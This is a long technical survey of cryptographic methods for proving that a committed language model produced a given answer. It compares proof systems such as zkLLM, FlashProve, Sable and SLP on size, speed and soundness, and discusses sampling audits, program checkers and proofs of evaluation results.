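The developer can close much of this gap by changing what it commits to. The commitments now contain three programs, each up to a fixed size, and each proof shows that two of them return y on x. The developer puts its model, including the weights, in all three.

A program that only looks up the answered questions in a table agrees with the model on all of them. If the table fits within the size limit, the steps above show that outsiders cannot distinguish commitments to the model from commitments to the table. The table contains only the questions and answers, so the proofs cannot reveal anything more. In the example with 2^w, the table would have one entry, 9, and w would stay hidden. A thirty-gigabyte table would hold ten million exchanges of 3,000 bytes each.

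The table works as a simulator. It does not conflict with Goldreich and Oren's theorem, just as the simulator for the voting scheme does not, because whoever uses it makes new commitments to the table and proves only true statements about those commitments.

This argument requires the questions to be independent of the commitments and proofs, as they would be if customers just asked what they wanted to know. It does not cover an attacker who studies the commitments before designing a question, because the table must be built before the commitments are. Bitansky's security argument for verifiable random functions uses a similar substitution. It replaces the committed function with one that agrees with it on every answered input but contains no information about the original function's value at one other input.

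With the extra secrecy, outsiders no longer learn that the public architecture produced y. The proof would also pass if the developer had used a lookup table instead of a model. A dishonest developer could use such a table to prepare answers in advance, but only to questions it can predict, such as those in a public benchmark.

### Comparison with zero-knowledge

An ordinary zero-knowledge proof works with a single binding commitment to the weights. The simulator can produce the proofs without the weights, so only the commitment still depends on the weights, and it hides them. This holds however an attacker chooses its questions. But a one-message version needs a shared string or a random oracle, and correctness then depends on that too.

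An effectively zero-knowledge proof also works with one binding commitment but needs no setup. Ilango gives an example in which Alice commits to two bits, reveals the one Bob asks for, and proves that it matches the commitment. The other bit must stay hidden. This can be seen as a very small model whose weights are the two bits and whose input selects one of them. A WI proof could reveal both bits, since only one pair matches the commitment. But one can test whether Bob learns the hidden bit. A prover with a simulator would pass this test, so Ilango's theorem provides a perfectly sound proof system that also passes it.

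The same reasoning applies to the toy model. A tester commits to either (2, 1) or (3, 5), answers only questions where both give the same answer, and checks whether the attacker can tell which pair is in the commitment. Another test could check whether an attacker recovers weights that are infeasible to compute from the answers. The three-commitment design might reveal such weights. The developer would have to choose these tests in advance and accept Ilango's additional assumptions.

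| | One commitment, zero-knowledge | One commitment, effectively zero-knowledge | Three commitments to weights, WI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models behind the answers | One | One | Up to three |
| What proofs may reveal beyond the answers | Nothing | Only what the chosen tests do not cover | Whatever all models with the same answers share |
| What correctness depends on | An honest shared string, or a hash function that behaves like a random oracle | A side formula that is really unsatisfiable | No setup or hardness assumption |

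### Who has to trust what

With three commitments and the pairing-based proofs of Groth, Ostrovsky and Sahai, outsiders can know that an accepted output is the only provable one without trusting anybody, even if the developer made the commitments improperly. This guarantee does not assume that any problem is hard, but outsiders do need to see the same three commitments as everyone else and run a verifier without errors.

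To keep the weights secret, the developer must assume that the commitments hide them and that the proofs are witness-indistinguishable. No one else needs these assumptions. In *A Generic Approach to Constructing and Proving Verifiable Random Functions*, Goyal, Hohenberger and colleagues (2017) found essentially the same construction as Bitansky at about the same time. They also built perfectly binding commitments from learning with errors and from learning parity with noise, a similar problem about bits. These commitments might resist quantum computers, but a quantum computer could still read the weights from the pairing-based proofs.

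## Proof size, proving time and the systems that exist for language models

The main obstacle to using the three-commitment design for a language model is proof size. The perfectly sound proofs described so far grow with every gate of the computation, and a language model needs trillions of gates for each word. For claims about billions of weights, existing systems can produce proofs of about 200 kilobytes to a few hundred megabytes, but these proofs are not perfectly sound.

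### Why perfectly sound proofs are long

If every solvable puzzle with a 1,000-bit solution had a perfectly sound one-message proof of only 30 bits, anyone could find out whether a given puzzle is solvable by running the verifier on all 2^30 possible proofs, about a billion, instead of searching through 2^1000 possible solutions. At least one proof would pass if and only if the puzzle were solvable. Very short proofs for every claim with a quickly checkable witness would therefore give fast algorithms for problems that computer scientists believe have none.

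Interaction and a small chance of error don't remove the difficulty. Goldreich and Håstad showed in *On the Complexity of Interactive Proofs with Bounded Communication* (1998) that if the two parties exchange only c bits in total, a randomized algorithm can decide the claim in time exponential in c, however long the witness is. In *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover* (2002), Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson limited the prover to b bits but put no limit on what the verifier sends. They proved that the opposite claims would then also have interactive proofs, with few messages and time exponential only in b. This would give surprisingly fast ways to show that one of the puzzles has no solution.

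Succinct systems escape because they are arguments. Some false statements have passing proofs, so trying every string decides nothing.

A perfectly binding commitment to a model is already as long as the weights, and a developer could make one by encrypting the weights under a short key. The key alone would then be a witness, so the results above would not rule out a short proof. Gentry, Groth and colleagues used a related idea in *Using Fully Homomorphic Hybrid Encryption to Minimize Non-Interactive Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2015), with encryption that lets anyone compute on data without decrypting it. The verifier runs the computation on the encrypted secret, and the prover only has to show what the encrypted result contains. For a language model, the encrypted computation would take the verifier far longer than running the model.

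In *Separating Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments from All Falsifiable Assumptions* (2011), Gentry and Wichs showed that some security proofs are impossible for short one-message arguments that cover all claims with quickly checkable witnesses. No security proof can base the soundness of these arguments on an assumption that a test can refute, such as the hardness of factoring, if it uses a cheating prover only by running it. Because the arguments are short, a cheater with unlimited time can find a false statement and a passing argument that together look like a true statement with an honest argument. If running this cheater helped to break the assumption, running an honest prover would help just as much, and the assumption would already be false.

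Hsieh, Jain and colleagues try to get around this barrier with their unprovability approach. *SNARGs for NP and Non-Signaling PCPs, Revisited* (Devadas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tries another way. Its security argument does more with the cheating prover than run it, so the barrier doesn't apply. The argument relies on learning with errors, or on pairings, together with a conjecture about polynomials over the real numbers that is unrelated to computational hardness. It proves soundness only for false statements fixed in advance, whereas a developer could choose its claim after seeing the public parameters. Most systems for language models use the simpler method of treating a hash function as a random oracle.

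### The length of a perfectly sound proof for one token

The construction of Groth, Ostrovsky and Sahai allows a rough estimate. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), a model with 7 billion one-byte weights multiplies each weight by an activation (an intermediate value of the run) and adds the product to a running total. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and adding the result to a 32-bit total takes roughly 900 NAND gates, so the circuit has about 6.3 trillion gates, not counting other steps.

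For each gate, the prover commits to the output bit with 3 group elements, shows that the committed value is a bit with 6 more, and shows that the gate follows its rule with another 6. The prover makes two complete proofs, one under each key, so each gate takes 30 elements in total. The proof for one token then has about 190 trillion elements, or 19 petabytes at the 100 bytes per element used in the estimate for the voting scheme. The three-commitment design has to check two runs of the model, which roughly doubles the proof's length.

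In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported a 183-kilobyte proof for a model of this size, which is about 100 billion times shorter.

Much of the 19 petabytes comes from breaking arithmetic into gates. In the later system of Groth and Sahai, which the referendum scheme uses, one equation can cover a sum of products with any number of terms. But the prover still has to commit to every weight, using 3 elements under each of two keys, and these commitments total at least 4 terabytes. A direct check needs at least one pairing per weight. At one millisecond each, 7 billion pairings take a single processor core 81 days.

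### Systems that people have built

Proof systems for ordinary programs are also too slow for language models. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) puts their overhead at 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the work of the computation itself. Systems designed for neural networks avoid most of this overhead by checking a whole matrix multiplication at once. They also use lookup tables for functions that are awkward to build from additions and multiplications.

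With these techniques, zkLLM could prove a run of a 13-billion-weight model in under 15 minutes, and *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) needed less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. But proving each generated token separately is wasteful. In a transformer, the calculation for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a finished text can go through the model in a single pass. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used this to prove a 512-token transcript of GPT-2 at 0.40 seconds per token. It also covers what an AI agent receives from external tools, and it proved one run of a coding assistant in about 100 seconds. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves GPT-2 at a similar speed of 174 tokens per minute, or 1,855 when many machines share the work.

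The largest language model whose inference has been proved so far is Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion weights. The prover is FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with researchers from several universities and the firm StarkWare, and presented in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the prover processes only the roughly 17 billion weights in use. The prover can run on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models.

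The table also includes two systems that prove only a sample of the computation. One is Song's FlashProve-Next, a separate project despite its name. The other is SLP, from *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026).

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights | Soundness relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 13 billion weights | A100 GPU | Under 15 minutes | 183 kB (7-billion version) | Yes | Hard problems on elliptic curves |
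| zkAgent | GPT-2 | | 0.40 s per token | | | Hardness assumptions |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | | 174 and 86 tokens per minute | | Yes | Hardness assumptions |
| NanoZK | Single blocks in the style of GPT-2 | One CPU | 94 s per block of width 128 | 83 kB for 12 layers | Yes | Discrete logarithms and a hash function |
| Jolt Atlas | GPT-2 and a smaller model | No special hardware | | | Yes | Pairings and a trusted setup |
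| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | No | Hash function as random oracle |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | One H100 GPU | About 221 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB per request | Yes | Hash function as random oracle |
| SLP (sampled) | Llama-2-70B | CPU server with 2 TB of memory | 1,259 s for 5 of 163 parts | 4.3 MiB | No | Trusted setup and an outside challenge |
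| FlashProve-Next (sampled) | Qwen3-0.6B | One RTX 6000D GPU | 450 s for 153 samples | 8 MiB | Intended | Hash function and an outside seed |

These systems are all arguments, so none is perfectly sound in the plain model, and no published system for language models appears to be.

Some entries in the table are less impressive than they look. *NanoZK* measured complete blocks only up to width 128, whereas GPT-2 has 12 blocks of width 768. It projects about 68 seconds per GPT-2 block on a GPU, or 14 minutes for the whole model. SLP used test parameters that its own software generated, so whoever ran the software could have kept the trapdoor. Song has not yet completed the argument that proofs from the listed version of FlashProve-Next are zero-knowledge.

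FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens per second includes prompt tokens. As *Sable* explains, each FlashProve proof by default checks only the one token that follows a text of up to 1,024 tokens, and only if the model always picks the likeliest token. The 24 requests took 221 seconds, or about 9 seconds per checked token. An optional mode checks every token of a reply against a looser criterion. Neither mode detects when the provider cuts a reply short. A *Sable* proof covers the whole reply, including the random choice of words and the point at which the model stops.

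The most informative measure of overhead is the ratio of proving to ordinary computation. *Sable* takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove tokens as its own engine takes to compute them, and proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. According to Pogorelec, FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as a standard serving program on the same model. The two ratios have different baselines, so they don't show which prover is faster. At FlashProve's ratio, a provider that spends one cent on computing an answer would spend another 72 to 94 cents on proving it. That may be acceptable for a disputed medical or legal answer, but probably not for every message of a chat service.

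Before checking FlashProve's proofs, a client must download a 6.5-megabyte commitment. The verifier then takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. The provider needs 39 minutes to make the commitment, which can serve 688,127 batches. That is about 16 million requests if each batch contains 24, the number Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, so a large service would have to renew the commitment often. *Sable* has no such limit for open weights, but if a company used it with secret weights, about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak them.

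*Sable*'s designers hope to shrink their proofs by recursion, which means proving that a verifier accepted the original proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) already uses recursion in a system that hides the weights and needs no trusted setup. But security arguments in the random oracle model don't cover recursive proofs, so recursion would weaken the theoretical case for soundness.

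FlashProve has a soundness proof checked by the proof assistant Lean and a slow reference verifier that the theorem covers. People would normally use a faster verifier written in C++. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same protocol. Any differences between them could include mistakes like the one in Dusk's verifier.

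Proofs about language models have attracted some commercial interest. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving which model version is running as technically tractable and useful to developers who worry about insiders tampering with their models. The start-up Attestable announced $20 million of funding in August 2026. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that the company claims to have made zero-knowledge proofs practical for language models, but labels its benchmarks alpha results.

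### Why the arithmetic has to be exact

A proof establishes an exact relation between whole numbers, while language models normally run in floating point, which keeps only a fixed number of leading digits. This rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, so (1000 + 4) − 1000 gives 0, while (1000 − 1000) + 4 gives 4. The order on a GPU can change with the program and the number of requests the GPU handles at once. The difference is usually tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and every later token may then be different.

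Engineers can write GPU programs whose results don't depend on how many requests run together, but these programs run about a fifth slower. A proof would still have to reproduce every floating-point rounding, so most designers replace the model with a version that uses only integers and fixed rounding rules.

The prover works modulo a prime, so its arithmetic differs from ordinary arithmetic. Modulo 7, for example, 3 × 5 equals 1, so a check modulo 7 would accept 1 as the answer. The prime in *Sable* is about 2^31, and a sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit numbers can already reach 2^29. *Sable* therefore gives a bound for every step, to guarantee that any relation that holds modulo the prime also holds for the integers.

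Each step must also have only one permitted result. *Sable* proves this for all of its steps. In SLP, the checks on some normalisation steps accept a small range of values, and Lim and Yong have not shown that every value in the range leads to the same tokens. A cheating prover might be able to search the range for a value that changes the answer.

Integer versions are less accurate than the models they replace. On a standard test text, *Sable*'s version of Qwen2.5-32B predicts the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. It scores 81.8% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% compared with 88.6% on school mathematics problems. FlashProve's version of Maverick disagrees with a 16-bit version at 6.8% of positions in one text collection and 9.4% in another. An early version of SLP stored one important set of values with only 12 bits, which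 made the small model TinyLlama produce nonsense. With about 24 bits, agreement rose to 85%. A proof could still have passed for the 12-bit version, because it concerns the integer model and not the original.

A provider has to accept this loss and serve the integer model to its customers, because it can prove only the answers that the integer model gives. If the original model agreed with the integer one at 90% of positions, independently at each, the two would agree on all 50 tokens of an answer only about once in 200 attempts. An honest provider serving the original model could not prove the other answers. Song adds that each failure to produce a proof would leak information, because whether a proof fails depends on the hidden activations.

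FlashProve-Next works directly with the values of the ordinary floating-point run. It records them and checks individual operations against a rounding tolerance that the provider fixed beforehand in its commitment to the model. In tests with five models, all 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix operations stayed within the tolerance. However, deviations small enough to resemble rounding also pass.

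### Proving only a sample

If proving everything costs too much, the developer can commit to the intermediate values of the whole run and then prove a few randomly chosen parts. SLP divides Llama-2-70B into 163 parts. It always proves the first and the last, which contain the question and the answer, and selects others at random from the remaining 161. If b of M candidates are wrong and the auditor checks s of them, the probability of missing every wrong one is

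C(M − b, s) / C(M, s),

where C(m, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from m. In the recorded run s was 3, so a single wrong part had a 3/161 chance of detection, or 1.9%. Twenty samples would raise this to 12.4%, or to 66.3% if eight parts were wrong.

Repeated audits help if the developer cheats in the same way each time. With three samples per audit, the chance of catching the developer reaches 50% after 37 audits and 95% after 160. This may deter a company that would save a little money on every request and lose its reputation if caught, but it offers little protection to a customer who cares about one particular answer.

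Sampling saves considerable time, but less than the sample size suggests. Proving 7 of TinyLlama's 47 parts, about 15%, takes 22% of the time needed to prove all 47. Lim and Yong also combined twelve requests in one proof, and proving them separately took 6.5 times as long. The combined requests share a single random sample, so if it misses the errors, twelve wrong answers can pass at once.

The developer must not be able to predict the sample. If the program derives it with the Fiat-Shamir transform, a cheating developer can retry in private until the sample avoids the wrong parts. One attempt on GPT-2 takes 12.5 milliseconds, so even if an audit caught 99.9% of attempts, the developer would need only about 1,000 tries, or 12.5 seconds, to get past it. Lim and Yong therefore have the auditor choose a random number after the developer has fixed its commitment, or take one from a public source.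 The developer may register only one commitment per request, since otherwise it could prepare many and pick one whose sample misses the wrong parts.

Song's default mode draws 105 samples from each of three groups of checks, which is enough to make choosing the samples by hashing safe. If half of the work in a group is wrong, all 105 samples miss it with probability 2^−105, so a provider that can try 2^64 hashes succeeds with probability at most 2^−41. If the seed comes from outside and the provider has at most 2^30 attempts, 51 samples per group keep the risk below one in a million. Catching a provider that does only 10% of the work wrongly takes 691 samples per group and about 6.6 times as much proving work as the default.

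These figures count wrong steps, and a provider can save a lot of work with few wrong steps. For example, it could set the activations for the early part of a prompt to zero from some layer onwards, and the later layers would then correctly compute zeros from zeros. Song estimates that this could avoid about 70% of the work of reading a prompt, while only about 4% of the total would count as wrong. FlashProve-Next's guarantee does not cover this attack, and the attack's effect on answer quality is unknown.

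### Traces, rerunning and attested hardware

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the server commits to all activations with a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top value fixes a long list but lets the server reveal single entries. The client picks a random output neuron and asks for its value and the values that feed into it. It checks the calculation directly with the committed weights, without a proof system, then moves to one of those inputs at random and repeats the check until it reaches the prompt.

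The path matters because two models' activations often differ clearly only in the late layers. A check of one random neuron would usually fall in an earlier layer, and it wouldn't connect the answer to the question. The server's extra work takes milliseconds instead of minutes. In experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the test caught every substituted model that behaved very differently from the advertised one. It also withstood several attempts to construct false activations, but these results don't prove soundness. The opened values reveal information about the weights, so the method in this form doesn't suit a secret model.

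The same paper describes a version with two competing servers, at least one of which must be honest. If their answers differ, the client narrows the disagreement until it finds a single step that it can check itself. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the model's size, so a model with billions of weights needs only a few dozen.

Someone who has the weights can check an output by rerunning the model, and the results don't have to match exactly. *TOPLOC* compares compact fingerprints of the activations in a way that tolerates differences between types of GPU. In its tests, it detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. If the weights are secret, the developer would have to give them to a regulator or auditor, and everyone else would have to trust that party's report.

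Attested hardware adds much less overhead than a proof and can keep the weights and the customer's question secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) classes both attested hardware and cryptographic proofs as "trusted computers" because each lets a user check which program produced an output. However, attested hardware requires trust in the chip maker. Existing schemes also rely on particular GPUs and, according to Song, do not extend to Google's and Amazon's own AI chips.

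### Live or public randomness for open weights

If the weights are public, a proof system can use short messages and still be sound against a prover with unlimited computing power. The results of Goldreich, Håstad and others don't rule this out, because the claim needs no witness and anyone can decide it by running the model.

Checking a single matrix multiplication shows the idea. Suppose a layer has the weights 2, 1 in its first row and 3, 5 in its second, and receives the activations 3 and 1. Modulo 7, the correct outputs are 0 and 0, but a cheating prover claims 0 and 1. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 4, multiplies the first row of weights by 1 and the second by 4, and adds the rows to get 14 and 21, which are both 0 modulo 7. Multiplying this combined row by the activations gives 0, but combining the claimed outputs with the same random numbers gives 4, so the verifier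 rejects the claim. The verifier would miss the false claim only if the second random number were 0, which happens one time in seven here and almost never modulo a large prime.

The GKR protocol extends this kind of check to a whole computation without the prover sending the intermediate values. Each round gives a cheating prover only a tiny chance of getting a false claim accepted, and that chance depends on the size of the number system, not on how long the prover computes. For a circuit with 1,000 layers of up to 2^40 gates each, the protocol has about 80,000 rounds. With a number system of size 2^124, the total chance of accepting a false claim is about 2^−106. The attack of Khovratovich and colleagues doesn't apply because no hash function chooses the challenges.

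At the end, the verifier has to take a polynomial that encodes the weights and evaluate it at a random point, which takes about one multiplication per weight. For a single token, this is as much work as running the model. For a text of 4,096 tokens, running the model takes 4,096 multiplications per weight, so the verifier does far less work than it would by running the model.

The challenges must come one at a time, because a prover that knew a challenge before sending the message being tested could adjust that message to pass. With a live verifier and 50 milliseconds per exchange, 80,000 rounds take a little over an hour, though protocols designed for matrix multiplication need fewer. The transcript of such an exchange convinces only that verifier. A public source of randomness would convince other people too, if a public record showed each message appearing before the random value that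 tests it. If the source published a value every three seconds, the proof would take almost three days. Anyone relying on the proof would also have to trust that nobody had told the prover the values in advance.

None of the systems in the table works this way. Even if a live verifier supplied their challenges, most would still be arguments, because their provers handle rounding and table lookups efficiently by making short commitments to intermediate values. Without these commitments, the circuit would have to compute every rounding bit by bit, which would make it much larger.

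If the weights are secret, the verifier cannot evaluate the polynomial, so the developer has to supply the value and show that it matches the commitment. If that commitment is shorter than the weights, it cannot be perfectly binding, so a developer with enough computing power could match it to a false value.

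## What a valid proof leaves open, and when a system can prove its answer

Suppose someone asks a model for the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, and it answers 51 instead of the correct 53. The developer can still give a valid proof that the committed model returned 51. A proof of the statement M(w, x) = y protects a customer against a provider who swaps the model, but not against the model's own mistakes.

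For this question, the customer could ask for better evidence, namely the multipliers 1 and −1. Because 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53, any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide 53, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. Since 53 divides both numbers, it is their greatest common divisor. Anyone can check this in a few seconds without knowing which model found the multipliers. The developer doesn't have to commit to any weights, convert the model to integers or spend minutes on a proof.

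### Checking the answer instead of the model

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed this idea for computer programs in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). A program checker receives an input x and a program P that is supposed to compute some function. It may also run P on other inputs. The checker must almost always approve the answer P(x) if P is correct on every input, and almost always report a fault if P(x) is wrong. It does not have to establish that P is correct in general, which is usually much harder.

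One example is a program P that decides whether two graphs are the same except for the names of their points. If P outputs yes, the checker marks a point in the first graph and tries the same mark on each point of the second until P accepts the marked graphs as matching. The checker then repeats this for the next point. Once it has matched every point, it has a complete renaming, which it can check without P.

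If P's answer is that the graphs differ, there is no renaming to find. The checker instead flips a coin to pick one of the two graphs, renames its points at random, and has P test whether the result matches the first graph. If the graphs differ, a correct program outputs yes exactly when the coin picked the first graph. If they are the same, the renamed graph looks the same whichever graph the coin picked, so P can only guess and soon fails when the test is repeated.

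Such checkers exist only for functions with a helpful structure. Formal proofs cover a wider range of questions. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows a fixed rule. The software that searches for the proof can be huge and unreliable, and may include a language model, because the kernel rejects faulty proofs. Users still have to trust the kernel and the axioms, and read the theorem to make sure it states what they wanted to know.

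### Models trained to convince a verifier

A model that usually gives the right answer may be unable to justify it. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) studies how to train a model to answer correctly and justify its answers. The model outputs an answer y to a question x, then responds to queries from a verifier V, which accepts or rejects the answer. People write V by hand for one kind of problem and prove that it is complete and statistically sound, meaning that it accepts any given wrong answer with probability at most s.

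The model's verifiability is the probability that it convinces V on a question drawn at random from a given distribution. A model with verifiability β gives the right answer with probability at least β − s. Verifiability is an average, so V may reject more answers when users ask unfamiliar questions. But soundness holds for each question separately, so the probability that V accepts a wrong answer is still at most s. A benchmark score gives no such guarantee, since a model that is right 90% of the time may be wrong about the question at hand.

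Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. They trained a small transformer with 6.3 million weights on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. The model had to give the divisor and two multipliers, such as 1 and −1 in the example above. V checks that the claimed divisor divides both numbers and that the multipliers produce it. This check involves no randomness, so s is zero.

| Training method | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
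|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | |
| Imitating accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In reinforcement learning, the model made its own attempts and learned from those that V accepted. This needed no example proofs but took more than a month. Adding intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm to the example proofs worked better and took about 75 minutes per run. At the rates in the last row, V would accept 960 of 1,000 answers, all of them correct, and reject 40, of which about 26 would also be correct.

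The experiment shows that a model can learn to produce proofs, but the result has no practical use in itself, because Euclid's algorithm finds the multipliers for every pair almost instantly. The method also needs a separately trained model for each kind of problem. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) treats correctness and checkability as separate properties, since a model may give sound, checkable proofs for some problems and wrong answers to others.

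Developers now commonly train large language models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Amit and colleagues regard as an implementation of their reinforcement method. This training rewards a model when a program confirms its answer, often by comparing it with a known solution. A user with a new question has no such solution, so this training alone does not give the user a way to check the answer.

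### Hiding which proof a system found

A developer may want to show that an answer is right without revealing how its system found it. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the example of someone with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem. That person could translate the claim that a formal proof of limited length exists into a claim about colouring a graph, then use the colouring protocol of Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson to make experts statistically certain that he or she has the proof. The experts would learn nothing about the proof except an upper limit on its length.

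Witness-indistinguishable (WI) proofs also suit this task. The statement is "theorem T has a formal proof of at most n symbols", and every such proof is a witness. Theorems generally have many proofs, just as 4 and −5 would have worked as multipliers for 212 and 159 instead of 1 and −1. A claim about a theorem needs no commitments, unlike a claim about secret weights, which needs three to create enough witnesses.

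It is also enough here to know that a witness exists, because T is true if it has a formal proof and the axioms prove nothing false. By contrast, the claim that "some weights give this output" is almost empty when the commitment is perfectly hiding. With the construction of Groth, Ostrovsky and Sahai, the developer could establish T in one message, with perfect soundness and no setup, and hide which proof it had found.

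This may not protect the idea behind the proof. If every proof of at most n symbols uses the same new lemma, a proof can reveal the lemma and still be WI. The developer can choose a larger n to include longer proofs that don't use the lemma, but it may not know whether any exist. A larger n also makes the checking circuit larger. At 30 group elements per gate and 100 bytes per element, a circuit with a billion gates already requires a 3-terabyte WI proof.

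The method is weaker still if the theorem is about something secret. Suppose a company commits to a secret program and wants to prove that the program meets a public specification. Every witness then contains the same program, so the company would again need several commitments or a stronger guarantee than WI.

### Answers without an exact specification

These methods require a specification precise enough for a program to check. "The largest number that divides both inputs" is one, but nobody has written one for a good summary or sound medical advice. Even an exact specification can miss what people want. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Allen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving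 car that is meant to stop at stop signs. Even with proof that the car's program ran as written, the owner may doubt that the program reflects this intention.

When no exact verifier exists, a person or another language model can judge the answer, but soundness then has to be established empirically. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) replaces the error-free verifier of the classical theory with one that may accept wrong answers and reject right ones, and bounds the two kinds of error separately. The bounds are useful only if someone can estimate how often the judge errs on the relevant questions.

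*Trust but Verify* (2026) used a language model as the verifier and found that the model became unreliable near the limits of its knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the answers the model accepted were hardly more accurate than those it rejected. A more capable verifier would do better on these questions, but the people who most need one are often asking about things that no available verifier knows well.

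A developer could commit to the judging model as well and prove that it approved the answer. This would stop the developer from inventing favourable verdicts but would not make the judge more reliable.

### What proofs of computation leave open

For most answers, then, outsiders can get at most a proof that a committed model computed them. How useful that proof is depends on facts outside it.

The model a developer commits to may not be the one it advertises. A developer could launch a new product, commit to last year's cheaper model, and give a valid proof with every answer. Gong and colleagues found that a valid proof does not even show that a model of the declared size computed the answer.

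A proof may also belong to a different request. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *VRMaaS* for reward models, which score other models' answers. They describe a marketplace that pays workers based on these scores, where a provider might present one answer's score as another's. In their experiment, a generic proof of a model's computation stayed valid after six kinds of substitution in the record of which request, model and settings it belonged to.

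Their own system makes this record part of what an auditor checks, and it rejected every substitution they tried. For models with 1 to 8 billion weights, producing the evidence took 50 to 206 seconds and checking it took 2 to 5 seconds. However, the implemented proof does not cover the step that turns the text of a request into the numbers the model works with. Liao and colleagues also say they do not prove that the reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned.

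Even if the proof concerns the right request, the input may be false. If a clinic submits another patient's X-ray, the model can analyse it correctly and the proof will pass. For data from the web, Allen and colleagues describe oracles, which show that a program fetched its input from a particular source. An oracle can confirm that a weather report came from a certain website, but not that the report is accurate.

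Without a public bulletin board, different people may also see different commitments. A regulator could then receive valid proofs about a carefully tested model while customers receive valid proofs about a cheaper one.

The developer can also leave out unfavourable outputs. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 30% of its runs on some question, depending on the random seed. A developer who runs it five times has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.3⁵) of getting at least one safe answer, and can publish that answer with a valid proof. An auditor can prevent this by choosing the seed in advance, since the model then has only one possible answer.

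It is harder to show that a log of real use is complete. If the developer numbered all requests and committed to each entry, a deleted entry would leave a gap, but a request that was never logged would not. Customers could check the log for their own requests, as voters check for their own ballots, but no outsider could do this for tests that the developer ran internally.

### Proofs of test results

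Developers also publish reports on how accurate or safe their models are, but outsiders usually cannot repeat the tests on a secret model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a zero-knowledge system for proving such test results. The auditor first decides what to measure and which results are acceptable. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts. Finally, the developer runs the committed model on those texts and proves the result. This order prevents the developer from tuning the model to the test, and the auditor never sees the weights.

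The standard measure is the model's loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the words that actually come next. If it gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the total loss is

ln 2 + ln 4 + ln 8 = ln 64 ≈ 4.16,

or 1.39 per word. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training on biomedical texts lowered the average loss on such texts from 1.32 to 0.99. This means that the typical probability of the right word rose from about 27% to 37%. With other test texts, the same method can compare a model's loss on texts about two groups of people, or look for an unusually low loss on one document, which suggests that the model has memorised it.

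Proving takes an estimated 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. Each estimate is the sum of separate measurements of the main operations on synthetic inputs, so a complete proof for a real model might take longer. Checking takes less than half a second, and proofs for the smaller models are 17 to 20 mebibytes long. Committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models, but the developer has to do this only once per model.

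Although the "PoT" in zkLLMPoT stands for "proof of training", the system does not prove how the developer trained the model, which is why it is fast. An earlier system, Kaizen, does prove training, but takes 882 seconds to prove one step for an image network with only 10 million weights. Training a large language model takes a great many steps, each much larger than that.

A loss on one text is an exact number, but safety reports often give rates, such as the share of answers that are harmful. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) presents proofs for such claims. It assumes that evaluating an answer takes a lot of effort, perhaps because a person has to read it, and lets the developer do most of the work.

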